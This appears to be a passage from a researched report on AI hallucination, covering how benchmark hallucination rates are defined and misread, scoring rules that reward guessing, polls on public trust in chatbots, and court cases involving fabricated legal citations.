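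The mistake has appeared in print, including in publications for people who work with AI. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, defines the hallucination rate as "incorrect answers divided by total answers". It then gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. Under that definition, the model's right and wrong answers would add up to 142% of the total. With the correct formula, about 40% of its answers were wrong, which fits the net score of 13 that the article also reports.

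*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026), an article on a small news site, says that Carbon "hallucinates 4.2% of the time". This seems to contain two mistakes. The number probably belongs to another model, Argon, which has a rate of 4% on the results page, while Carbon's is 11%. "Of the time" also suggests a share of all answers, which is not what the published rate measures. But Carbon happens to answer between 4% and 5% of all questions wrongly, so the sentence is almost true.

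Other journalists have explained the measure more accurately. When Gemini 3 Flash scored 91%, Vice told readers that this was not the percentage of its answers that were wrong, and TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* described it as a tendency to bluff when the model doesn't know. That description is slightly off, because graders can check only whether an answer is right, not whether the model knew it. A lucky guess therefore counts as correct and isn't included in the rate.

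These examples can't show how many readers misunderstand the figure. But the mistake is easy to make, because "hallucination rate" sounds like how often a model hallucinates, and on other tests, including Vectara's, it means a share of all answers. In most of these cases, the mistake makes a model look much less accurate than it is. For a knowledgeable model that rarely declines to answer, the reported rate can be three times the share of questions it gets wrong.

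### Why ordinary scoring rewards guessing

Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". If a model has a 20% chance of being right, guessing earns it 0.2 points on average, while abstaining earns it nothing. Because wrong answers aren't penalized, guessing scores better on average than abstaining whenever the model has any chance of being right, even 1%.

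Kalai and colleagues, the OpenAI-led team that ran the birthday experiment, argue that this is a large part of why hallucination persists through post-training. Developers want high scores on the best-known benchmarks. If two models have the same knowledge but one guesses whenever it is unsure, that model will rank higher, so developers end up selecting for guessing.

Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to tell the model in advance how sure it needs to be. If the required confidence is *t*, a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model with probability *p* of being right can then expect to score

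*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

from answering. This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*, so answering pays only above the stated confidence. A threshold of 50% corresponds to a penalty of 1 point, 75% to a penalty of 3, and 90% to a penalty of 9.

AA-Omniscience's net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, so a model gains on average by answering whenever it is more than 50% sure. That suits someone for whom a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good. A lawyer looking for precedents would want a much higher threshold. If each wrong answer loses *k* points instead, Fable 5.1 scores 68 − 22*k* per 100 questions and Carbon scores about 59 − 5*k*. Fable scores higher only if *k* is below roughly a half, which means a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right one does good.

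The choice of scoring rule has changed real rankings. *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates*, also from DeepLearning.AI, reported that in spring 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on the benchmark, 57%, but came third on net score with 20, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (33) and Claude Opus 4.7 (26). GPT-5.5's figures imply about 37 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with roughly 20 for Opus 4.7.

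Guessing isn't always bad, though. Artificial Analysis' post announcing the benchmark, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), distinguishes facts, which a model should never make up, from work such as programming, where an attempt that might fail can still be useful. A programmer can test the code by running it, but someone who asks for the heating value of coal coke usually has no such test at hand.

Developers now have more reason to train models to abstain. Artificial Analysis combines nine tests into a widely followed Intelligence Index, giving 10% of the weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to one minus the hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) lists fewer hallucinations as one reason Gemini 4 Argon caught up with GPT-6 Astra on the version of the index used at the time.

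The odd denominator also affects this incentive. If Fable 5.1 learned one more answer per 100 questions, as in the example above, it would gain 0.10 points on the index for accuracy and lose about 0.11 for its higher hallucination rate. A developer in that position would score slightly higher on the index by not teaching the model the extra answers. The net score doesn't have this flaw, because every new right answer raises it.

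The lowest hallucination rates on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* benchmark have fallen since it launched. At launch the lowest was 26%, for Claude 4.5 Haiku, which answered only 16% of the questions correctly. In the spring of 2026 the lowest rates on the leaderboard were between 17% and 25%. By the autumn Argon was at 4%, on the newer and harder questions. The drop fits the argument that scoring shapes behaviour but doesn't prove it, since customers were also complaining to developers about invented facts. Other developers have made a different choice, since Fable 5.1 guesses more than Fable 5 did.

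### What the inevitability proofs show

Several papers claim to prove that hallucination is inevitable, but their proofs are narrower than their titles suggest and don't rule out models learning to abstain.

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) uses a mathematical method called diagonalisation. A language model is a computer program, so we can put all the models of the relevant kind in one numbered list and all the questions in another. The paper then defines the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's output, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's output, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong about at least one question.

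The proof rules out a model that answers every question correctly under every possible set of facts. It doesn't show how often a model will be wrong about our world, because it uses facts constructed to make the models fail. An error rate of one in a billion would be consistent with the proof. Its definition of hallucination includes any output that differs from the correct answer, even "I don't know", so it doesn't rule out a model that abstains instead of stating falsehoods.

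A second kind of proof does quantify errors. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) showed that a model must sometimes produce false statements about arbitrary facts if its probabilities match the statistics of its training text. The later bound on birthdays develops the same idea, and both results concern models that have only been pretrained. Post-training can change how a model behaves when it is unsure, and the bounds don't apply to a system that declines to answer often enough. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that answers from a database and a calculator and outputs "I don't know" to everything else.

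A model can't perfectly predict which of its answers will be wrong, so a penalty for errors helps only to the extent that the model's confidence tracks its accuracy. Although Carbon was instructed to answer only when confident, it declined or only partly answered more than a third of the questions on version 1.1 and still got almost 5% wrong. It also gave about nine fewer right answers per 100 than Fable 5.1. Developers could probably reduce its errors further by making it abstain more, but it would then withhold some correct answers too.

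## Has public trust in chatbot answers risen as errors fell?

Americans have become less distrustful of AI information since 2024, but few trust it strongly, and one poll found no improvement between spring 2025 and spring 2026. It is harder to say whether public opinion has lagged behind the technology, because pollsters mostly ask how much people trust AI, not how often they think it is wrong.

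### Polls that repeated their questions

For Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), interviewers telephoned 1,562 adults nationwide in early April 2025 and asked how much of the time they thought they could trust information generated by AI. Four percent said almost all of the time, and another 18% said most of the time. When the pollsters asked 1,397 adults the same question in March 2026 for *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the shares were 3% and 18%.

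AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research institute NORC, asked a similar question in the summers of 2024 and 2026. In *State of the Facts 2024*, 64% of 1,019 adults had little or no confidence that AI chatbots and search results give people reliable facts. In *State of the Facts 2026*, the share was 49% of 1,036 adults.

| Poll | Answer | Earlier | Later | Change in points | Margin on the change |
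|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, 2025 to 2026 | Can trust AI most or almost all of the time | 22% | 21% | −1 | ±4 |
| | Can hardly ever trust AI | 24% | 27% | +3 | ±4 |
| | Has used AI to research a topic | 37% | 51% | +14 | ±4 |
| AP-NORC, 2024 to 2026 | Extremely or very confident in AI information | 5% | 9% | +4 | ±3 |
| | Not very or not at all confident | 64% | 49% | −15 | ±6 |
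| | Chat programs always or often factual | 8% | 16% | +8 | ±4 |
| | Chat programs rarely or never factual | 51% | 41% | −10 | ±6 |

The margins in the last column are approximate and combine the sampling error of both polls. The published margins for single results are ±2.5 and ±3.3 points for the telephone polls and ±4.0 and ±4.1 points for the AP-NORC polls. The ±2.5 seems to leave out the extra uncertainty from weighting the sample to match the population, so the table assumes that weighting added as much uncertainty in 2025 as in 2026.

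All the changes AP-NORC found are larger than sampling error, but neither of the changes in trust that Quinnipiac found is. The share of people who usually trust AI could have fallen by about five points or risen by about three between the two telephone polls, so these polls rule out a large improvement but not a small one.

Use of AI clearly rose, though some of the 14-point increase in using it for research may come from changes to the question. In 2025 interviewers skipped it for anyone who had said they never used AI tools such as ChatGPT, and in 2026 they read out a different list of activities. A larger survey also found an increase, with 49% of American adults using chatbots in February 2026 (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*), up from 33% in 2024 (Guskin and Schreier, 2026, *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*). The wording of that question changed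 too, but Pew Research Center (2026), which conducted the later survey, reports 5,119 respondents and a margin of error of 1.6 points, so sampling error can't explain the 16-point gap.

Meanwhile, the share of people expecting AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose from 44% to 55% (Quinnipiac University, 2026). Trust in AI's information stayed about the same in those polls, so the trust question probably measures more than whether people like AI.

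### Why the polls might disagree

The simplest explanation is that the polls cover different periods. AP-NORC's respondents could have gained confidence before April 2025, after March 2026, or both. An early gain would have preceded the large fall in errors that came with GPT-5, while a late one may mean that opinion followed accuracy after a delay. AP-NORC's trend has no data between the two summers, so it can't show when confidence rose. In an October 2023 AP-NORC poll, 61% had little or no confidence in information from AI chatbots, so there was no sign of improvement before summer 2024.

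Differences in survey method are a less likely cause, because each organisation used the same method both times. Quinnipiac's respondents spoke to an interviewer and nearly all of AP-NORC's answered online, which may affect how much distrust people express. But that would explain a difference in the level of distrust better than a difference in its trend.

The rise in confidence does not seem to be part of a general recovery of trust. AP-NORC also asked how much people trust various sources for information about the government. The share who trusted AI chatbots "not at all" fell from 61% to 41%. That share fell from 22% to 18% for national newspapers and from 28% to 26% for social media, while trust in federal agencies declined. Chatbots still came last, with 7% of people trusting them a great deal or quite a bit, compared with 12% for social media and 27% for public broadcasters.

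New users may explain much of the change in these figures. The share of people who never get information about the government from a chatbot fell 18 points, from 69% to 51%, while complete distrust fell 20 points. People may have tried chatbots and found them better than they expected, or they may have started using them because they already trusted them more. AP-NORC surveyed a new sample each time, so it's impossible to tell from its figures which came first, or whether the same people changed their answers to both questions.

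### Health, news and other countries

Several other surveys asked about trust only once, so they can't show a trend, and comparing them with each other is risky. Verasight's *How people are using AI while trust lags* (2026) reports that about 38% of adults thought they could trust AI to provide correct information at least most of the time. Verasight, a survey company, published the page in May 2026, but the data are from April 2025, when Quinnipiac's telephone poll found 22%. It would therefore be a mistake to read the 38% as a rise from the 21% Quinnipiac found in March 2026.

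Two polls taken days apart therefore differed by about 16 points, more than any change in trust in the table. In both, 51% chose "some of the time", but the lowest option differed. Quinnipiac offered "hardly ever", which 24% chose, while only 12% chose Verasight's "none of the time", which is harder to agree with. Verasight also used an online panel and asked about "correct information", so the answer options may not account for the whole gap. NORC has its own series on AI adoption, but its *AI Adoption Report* (2026) says only the November 2025 wave measured trust in information from AI.

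In The Center Square's *Poll* (2026), 57% of 2,585 voters surveyed in June 2026 said they had little or no trust in AI to provide accurate and unbiased information on politics and current events. The question combines accuracy with bias, so someone who thinks a chatbot gets its facts right but leans left or right could give the same answer as someone who thinks it makes things up.

In AP-NORC's full results (2026), the share of people who trust AI for accurate information about the outcome of an election rose from 7% in 2024 to 15% in 2026. The question changed from chatbots to AI-powered search between the two surveys, so the increase may partly reflect that change. AP-NORC's press release incorrectly reports the same percentages as a rise in the use of AI-powered search results.

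A Quinnipiac University poll found that 20% of adults had used AI for medical advice. It also asked people to imagine that an AI tool had been proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Even then, only 3% would rely solely on the AI, 14% solely on a human, and 81% wanted both. This suggests that better accuracy alone wouldn't persuade many people to do without a human. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, took the result as a sign of how little people trust AI. That seems too strong, because a doctor and a program may make different mistakes, so a patient who fully accepted the premise could still sensibly want both.

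Evidence from outside the United States is thinner. *AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026) uses polling data from more than 40 countries, but Morning Consult, the company that collects the data, asks whether people trust an AI brand "to do the right thing". A person could think well of OpenAI and still doubt what ChatGPT tells them about tax law, or the reverse. Ryser and colleagues did ask about hallucinations, but only once, and their sample, mostly people in Germany and Switzerland, was not representative. Neither source shows whether the American trend holds elsewhere.

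### What Claude users worry about

People who use a chatbot regularly have seen its errors for themselves, and many mention them unprompted. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, Anthropic invited everyone with an account on its chatbot, Claude, to an interview during one week in December 2025. A version of Claude interviewed 80,508 people in 159 countries. Claude then sorted their answers into categories, recording every concern each person raised.

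Unreliability was the most common concern, at 26.7%, ahead of jobs and the economy at 22.3% and the loss of human autonomy at 21.9%. The category covers hallucinations, fake citations and the time people spend checking answers. One Brazilian employee had to take photos to convince an AI that it was wrong. Even so, 81% of those interviewed said that AI had already taken a step towards what they wanted from it.

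These interviews are good evidence that errors still bother people who know the technology well, but poor evidence about the public. The people interviewed had all signed up for Claude and then volunteered to spend time talking to an AI about AI. Gottfried and colleagues found that about one in ten American adults or fewer use Claude. The participants came from all over the world, and nobody weighted their answers to match any population. The interviewer was also a version of the product many of them worried about, which may have made some people more polite and others more eager to complain.

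By contrast, in another survey from the same company (Anthropic, 2026), the most common fear was job loss, at 64%, followed by people becoming dependent on AI for thinking, at 56%, and misinformation, at 52%. YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans online in November and December 2025 and weighted the sample to match the population.

The questions put to Claude users and YouGov's respondents were too different to show that users worry about errors while everyone else worries about jobs. The Claude users described their concerns in their own words, while YouGov's respondents picked from a list of 20 harms, which makes it easy to tick one they would never have brought up themselves. "Misinformation" also covers deliberate lies that people spread with AI, which are a different problem from a chatbot getting a date wrong. Many non-users do think about accuracy. In the survey by Gottfried and colleagues,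 most people who don't use chatbots gave possible inaccuracies as a reason, although lack of interest was the most common major reason.

### What a trust question measures

Trust in the telephone polls might have stayed flat even if the public had followed every improvement. In OpenAI's tests on ordinary prompts, about 79% of GPT-4o's answers and 88% of gpt-5-main's had no major error. A respondent who knew exactly how accurate ChatGPT was could reasonably have said they could trust AI "most of the time" in both April 2025 and March 2026.

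The flat line looks like what Lee and See call poor resolution, but the question has only four possible answers, so it misses any change of opinion too small to move someone from one answer to the next.

The level of trust is more revealing than the trend. In 2026, 76% of respondents said that they could trust AI only some of the time or hardly ever. That answer is too pessimistic if it is read as an estimate of how often ChatGPT is right about everyday questions. But it makes more sense if people take "can trust" to mean "can accept without checking", as they may. If one answer in nine contains a serious error and you can't tell which one, you might well decide that you can't trust any of them on something important.

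AP-NORC came closer to asking about error rates when it asked how often chat programs' results are based on factual information. On everyday questions, "often" would be a fair answer, and the 41% who said "rarely" or "never" were too pessimistic. They may be pessimistic about information in general, though, since 34% said the same about media reporting. The share who thought chat programs were always or often factual rose from 8% to 16% in two years, nearly matching the share for the media, which rose from 17% to 18%.

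Other question wordings produce much more favourable results. In AP-NORC's 2026 poll, 35% of people said it was easy to use AI to get reliable information in their daily lives, and 24% said it was difficult. In the YouGov survey, 75% thought AI was at least as good as humans at research tasks. Some of those people must also doubt AI's answers, since only 9% of AP-NORC's respondents were very or extremely confident in them. The two views needn't conflict, because human researchers make mistakes too, and a source can be useful even if its answers need checking.

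"AI" is also a broad term. Before asking about trust, Quinnipiac's interviewers described it as technology for tasks such as creating text and images and making decisions. When Gottfried and colleagues asked people what technology they first associated with AI, about three in ten named chatbots, around one in ten named robots or science fiction, and roughly as many named images and videos. Someone thinking of fake videos could reasonably say that they hardly ever trust AI-generated information, and more realistic fakes would give them more reason to say so. In the 2026 telephone poll, 28% of people said that they had shared a video and later found out that it was AI-generated. Such experiences could lower the trust figure even as chatbots became more accurate.

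The mix of users also changes from one poll to the next. In April 2025, 43% of people who used AI tools very often trusted AI most or almost all of the time, compared with 11% of people who never used them. If 6% of adults moved from never using AI to using it very often, and took on the average trust of their new group, overall trust would rise by about two points, all else being equal. Overall trust could therefore stay flat while trust fell slightly among people with the same level of use, although polls of this size can't detect a two-point change.

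The one hint of such a fall comes from people who felt they knew a great deal about AI. The share of them who usually trusted it dropped from 39% in 2025 to 25% in 2026. But this group had fewer than 200 people each time, and the tables cover so many groups that one could easily show a drop like this by chance. The people who call themselves knowledgeable in 2026 may also differ from those who did in 2025. If the drop is real, though, it is evidence against the idea that people distrust AI mainly because they haven't kept up with it.

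### Has perception lagged?

Public opinion has probably changed, since AP-NORC's results show a clear fall in distrust on several questions over two years. Strong trust is still rare in both repeated polls, but this alone doesn't show that trust has lagged behind improvements in accuracy. That level of trust might be about right for chatbots that still make serious errors.

The polls can't show whether trust has lagged behind accuracy, because they don't measure how much people's beliefs about accuracy have changed. The share of people with little or no confidence in AI information fell by about a quarter between 2024 and 2026. The share of ChatGPT answers with serious errors fell by nearly half when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, and has probably fallen further since. These two declines can't be compared directly, because the poll counts people and the error rate counts answers. For example, everyone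 could have lowered their estimate from 20 bad answers in 100 to 11 and still have told a pollster that they were "not very confident".

The polls also predate the latest models. The telephone polls ended before GPT-5.5 Instant became ChatGPT's default in May 2026, and AP-NORC finished its interviews a few weeks before the release of GPT-6 Astra. People who had used only a free chatbot, or had last tried one a year earlier, would in any case have been judging a weaker product than the one in the newest tests.

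Quinnipiac, AP-NORC and Verasight offered respondents words such as "sometimes" and "most". A better survey would ask people how many out of 100 answers from the chatbot they use contain a serious mistake. Pollsters could ask the same people every year while experts graded a sample of answers from the same chatbots. If people said 20 in both years while the true number fell from 20 to 11, their estimate would have lagged the true number by nine answers in 100. If they said 11 both times, they would have been too trusting in the first year and right in the second.

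## How do court cases and news reports keep the problem in view?

People can learn about AI errors without using a chatbot. Lawyers have cited invented cases in court, a consulting firm has partly refunded a government over AI errors, and Google's search engine has recommended eating rocks. These incidents are good evidence that serious errors reach courts and governments, but a poor guide to how often chatbots are wrong, because reporters don't write stories about citations that turn out to be real.

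### From a serving cart to a Wall Street apology

In the first famous case, Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca because a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight, according to the Manhattan federal court's *Mata v Avianca sanctions order* (2023). When Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case, Mata's lawyers used ChatGPT to research their reply and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. Avianca's lawyers identified the fakes, but Mata's lawyers did not withdraw the filing, according to Louisiana Law Blog (2023). They also gave the court copies of the fake opinions, which ChatGPT had generated too, as Charlotin notes in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of such rulings.

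In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also made them write to Mata and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He punished them for defending the fake cases as well as filing them.

The next well-known ruling came from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), Jake Moffatt had used a chatbot on Air Canada's website while booking a flight after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could travel first and apply for the cheaper bereavement fare within 90 days. According to the law firm Lerners, the reply linked to a page that ruled this out, but Moffatt did not open it and learned the real policy from the airline's employees. Moffatt claimed $880. Law360 reports that Air Canada in effect suggested the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal rejected this and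 held the airline responsible.

The Air Canada case, often cited as an example of hallucination, may not be one. Moffatt booked in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the airline may well have been using an older kind of chatbot that selects from prepared replies, though a customer would have had no way to tell.

In May 2024 Google released AI Overviews to everyone in the United States, and people were soon sharing bizarre ones on social media. Google's account of the errors, *AI Overviews*, traces advice on eating rocks to a satirical article that a geological software company had republished. A suggestion to use glue to keep cheese on pizza came from a discussion forum. Google made more than a dozen changes, including limits on satire and forum material.

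Google maintained that AI Overviews generally don't hallucinate, since they draw on web pages. It has a point about the rocks answer under the *HalluLens* definition, but that distinction doesn't help someone looking for advice. Google also said that many of the screenshots were fake, including ones about smoking while pregnant and leaving dogs in cars. If that's true, people fabricated some of the public evidence that AI makes things up. Google had an obvious interest in saying so, but it did admit that the answers about rocks and glue were real.

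The errors in Deloitte's report for the Australian government took longer to surface. The government paid A$440,000 for the report, which its employment department published in July 2025. Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, alerted the media to the errors. These errors included references to nonexistent academic papers and an invented quotation from a federal court judgment, according to AP (2025). Deloitte issued a revised version that disclosed the use of an OpenAI model and insisted that the findings and recommendations were unaffected, Fortune (2025) reports. CFO Dive reports that Deloitte refunded just over A$97,000, which is about 22% of the price.

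By 2026 every large law firm knew the risk. Sullivan & Cromwell, regarded as one of Wall Street's best firms, has more than 900 lawyers, and its manual required them to check everything an AI tool produced. On 9 April it still filed an emergency motion with invented and misquoted authorities in a New York bankruptcy case, as Wilbur (2026) recounts in *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors*. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that a second review inside the firm missed the false citations. Lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner, who represented other parties in the case, found them.

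The firm apologised to the judge nine days after filing the motion, submitted a corrected version and rechecked its other filings in the case. It listed about three dozen errors, according to ABA Journal's *Elite Wall Street law firm apologizes for error-laden motion created by AI*, but said some were clerical mistakes unrelated to AI.

In both American court cases, lawyers whose clients stood to gain found the errors. Rudge, who found the errors in Deloitte's report, knew its subject well. Most chatbot answers never get a reader with that kind of motive or expertise, so the errors that become public come disproportionately from places where somebody checks.

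### What the court database counts

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, started his database in April 2025 because he could find little data on hallucinations in legal work. It covers decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's allegation isn't enough, though Charlotin makes some exceptions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Most entries involve fake citations. He doesn't try to count every fake citation or every use of AI in court.

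The number of cases in Charlotin's database has grown very quickly. Willison (2025), in the blog post *AI Hallucination Cases*, put it at 116 on 25 May 2025. Charlotin's own page listed 1,455 on 17 May 2026. Robert (2026), in the *ABA Journal* profile *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, put it at 2,334 by 23 November.

That is a twentyfold rise in 18 months, but it exaggerates the growth of the problem. Charlotin had been collecting cases for only a month or two when Willison wrote, so many older decisions were probably still missing. The total is also cumulative, so it would keep rising even if new cases became rare.

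New cases are a better guide, and they fell during 2026. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by the time of the article. At that pace, the fourth-quarter total would be about 200.

This fall will shrink as Charlotin finds more decisions. He added 879 cases between 17 May and 23 November. If the second quarter's cases were spread evenly over its three months, about 700 of those were decided after 17 May, and roughly 175 were older decisions that he found late. Still, late additions would have to nearly double the fourth-quarter figure for it to match the third quarter's.

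Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline, and he doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered". Nobody knows how many court filings people prepare with AI, so his count can't be converted into an error rate.

AI's legal work can still be unsound even though fake citations have fallen. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes tests in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or relied on decisions that other courts had set aside. Anyone can look up whether a case exists, but it takes a careful lawyer to notice that a real case has been misused. Charlotin also records misrepresented cases, but courts probably miss more of these than of the invented ones.

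Hicks also notes that most of the decisions involve people representing themselves, while more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. The pattern is similar in Britain, where the barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate list. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) provisionally attributes 64% of entries to people without a lawyer and 18% to lawyers or their firms. Lee includes suspected and disputed cases and warns that the percentages don't show which group makes more errors.

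News reports often use looser counts that include AI problems other than hallucination. In November 2026 the *Guardian* reported that AI problems had affected at least 25 court cases in England and Wales that year, a figure from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) describes one in which a police officer had asked Microsoft's Copilot to turn a mother's interviews into the most "tear-jerking" statement possible. The judges condemned how the officer had prepared the statement, so treating all 25 cases as hallucinations would be overcounting.

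### Why total errors can rise as models improve

The total number of faulty answers depends on how many people use a chatbot, how many answers each of them reads and what share of those answers is wrong. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023, according to the news site Tech.eu, and OpenAI reported 1.2 billion in September 2026. Use has therefore grown twelvefold, counting users only. Suppose the error rate fell to a quarter of its old level over the same period:

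| | 2023 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly users | 100 million | 1.2 billion |
| Answers per user per week (assumed) | 10 | 10 |
| Share of answers with a serious error (assumed) | 20% | 5% |
| Faulty answers per user per week | 2 | 0.5 |
| Faulty answers per week in total | 200 million | 600 million |

The average user sees a quarter as many errors, but the total number of errors triples (12 × ¼ = 3). A news reader who hears about errors from all over the world may notice only the increase. To keep the total constant, the error rate would have had to fall by 92%, to a twelfth of its old level.

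The fourfold fall in the error rate is an assumption, because nobody has measured ChatGPT on the same ordinary questions in both years. It is close to the drop from o3 to gpt-5-thinking in OpenAI's tests, but the default model improved much less at that point. People may also ask more questions per week than in 2023, which would increase the total further.

This arithmetic can also explain why a total stops rising. Tech.eu reported over 800 million weekly users in October 2025, so the number grew by at most half over the next year. Over that period, any fall in the error rate of more than a third would have reduced the number of faulty answers, unless each user asked more questions. In law firms, use has little room left to grow. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, the law students who work at firms over the summer, used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier.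 Charlotin's quarterly figures may have fallen because accuracy improved faster than use grew, although more careful checking would produce the same pattern.

Checking citations can lower or raise the number of cases in the database. A lawyer who finds a false citation before filing keeps a case out, while an opponent who finds one afterwards can add a case. Both now have free software for checking, and judges know what to look for. If errors tripled and the share caught and reported doubled, reported errors would increase sixfold.

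Many people also work with tools that are less accurate than the newest chatbots. A 2025 article cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reported hallucination rates of 17% to 33% for legal research products that search a database of real cases before answering. A firm that subscribes to such a product may keep using it long after better ones appear.

Rulings also come out well after the errors they describe. In April 2026 a senior prosecutor in England decided to continue prosecuting a boy for something he allegedly did at age 11, and her written reasons relied on a ruling that does not exist. The Crown Prosecution Service disclosed those reasons in October, and the boy's lawyers then found the error, as Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026) recounts. The High Court called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but decided that the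 mistake made no difference to the outcome, according to Rose's *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (2026).

The judgment came six months after the error, and OpenAI had changed ChatGPT's default model twice in that time. (The *Guardian* understands that the false citation came from an AI response in an internet search, so the prosecutor may never have opened a chatbot.) The delay can be longer. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes sanctions in Delaware over a brief from the previous year. People who read about such rulings are learning about models that were in use six months or a year earlier.

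### The "getting worse" headlines of May 2025

In May 2025 the *New York Times* and *New Scientist* both ran headlines that AI hallucinations were getting worse. Their main evidence was OpenAI's testing of o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models it had released the month before. On PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures, o3 answered 33% of the questions wrongly, compared with 16% for its predecessor, o1.

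OpenAI's system card for the new models shows that the share of correct answers also rose, from 47% for o1 to 59% for o3. So o1 left about 37 of every 100 questions unanswered, while o3 left only about 8. Answering more often explains only part of the increase in errors. Among the questions each model answered, the share of wrong answers rose from about 25% to 36%, so o3 was less reliable on this test.

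The increase was smaller on SimpleQA, where o1 answered 44% of the questions wrongly and o3 answered 51% wrongly. Some summaries of the story mixed the two tests. Graffius, for example, compares rates of 33–51% for the o3 series on PersonQA and SimpleQA with about 16% for o1. But the 16% is o1's rate on PersonQA alone, so comparing it with the 51% from SimpleQA makes the increase look much larger than it was.

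The headlines were accurate about those models on those tests, neither of which allowed web search. OpenAI's later results on ordinary ChatGPT prompts gave them some support, since o3 made major errors slightly more often than GPT-4o. But GPT-5 came out three months later, and its reasoning version made major errors on those prompts less than a quarter as often as o3, though it improved much less on SimpleQA. After that, the May stories still gave a fair picture of how chatbots did on obscure facts without web search, but they were badly outdated on everyday questions.

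### Does coverage change what people believe?

Research on other risks makes it plausible that this publicity keeps trust low. In 1979 the psychologists Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic compared two American newspapers' coverage of causes of death with the actual death rates. The papers gave far more space to homicides and accidents than to most diseases, and people's estimates of how many deaths each caused were skewed in a similar direction. Combs and Slovic were cautious about concluding that the coverage had shaped the estimates, since newspapers may cover homicide heavily because readers already care about it.

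Chatbot errors seem prone to the same distortion. An invented court case is surprising, easy to verify and embarrassing to someone important, unlike a correct answer about a tax deadline. *A major KPMG report on AI* (Hale, 2026) covers an accounting firm's report on AI that was full of AI hallucinations, a story few editors would turn down. Google said that practically nobody had asked how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread, so millions of people heard about an error that almost none of them would have seen otherwise.

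All of this concerns what people are likely to hear. Showing that it changes their beliefs would take an experiment. Researchers would give some people a story about a fake citation and others an unrelated story, then ask both groups how many of a chatbot's answers out of 100 they expect to be wrong, both right after reading and a month later. Without such a test, the claim that coverage keeps trust low is an assumption.

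The evidence that people learn about hallucinations from others is somewhat better. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, at least 14% of language model users had heard of hallucinations without having noticed one themselves. They may have heard of them in the news, but they could just as easily have learned from a colleague or in a university course. We also can't tell from their having heard of hallucinations how common they think they are.

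American polls suggest that news of chatbot errors doesn't have a very strong effect on trust. Between the summers of 2024 and 2026, distrust of AI information fell by 15 points in AP-NORC's polls, even as the number of known court cases rose into the thousands and the May 2025 stories and the Deloitte refund made news. Coverage may have stopped distrust from falling further. But if it were the main influence on trust, distrust should have risen. Other influences, such as people's own use of chatbots, probably outweighed the coverage.

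Publicity has also prevented fewer errors than some observers hoped. When the Mata story broke in 2023, Willison expected it to "inoculate" lawyers and other professionals against similar mistakes, but two years later he called that assumption naive. There might have been even more cases without the publicity, but knowing about the danger clearly wasn't enough to prevent them. Sullivan & Cromwell's training told its lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything".

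## Why might trust lag behind an improving model?

Experiments directly support two explanations. People lose trust in a machine after seeing it make mistakes, and they learn little about its accuracy when nobody tells them which answers were right. A third explanation, that people are judging old or free models, rests mostly on anecdotes. The other explanations are closer to conjecture. Users may be asking harder questions than before, the remaining errors may be harder to notice, or people who say they distrust AI may be thinking of the companies behind it. None of the experiments followed the same people while a real chatbot improved, so applying their findings to the polls takes some guesswork.

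### Seeing a machine make mistakes

The best-known evidence is about forecasting and predates ChatGPT. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked 361 people to act as business-school admissions officers and predict how past students had ranked among their classmates, using details such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made predictions from the same data. In a practice round of 15 students, some participants saw the model's results, some saw their own, some saw both, and a control group skipped the round. Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's next ten predictions or their own, with $1 for each prediction within five percentiles of the student's actual rank.

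The model was more accurate, but people who had seen its results were less likely to bet on it. The same thing happened when people forecast air traffic, where their error was nearly twice the model's, and when they chose between the model and a stranger. Of the participants who saw both sets of results, 83% saw the model do better, and even they were less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform.

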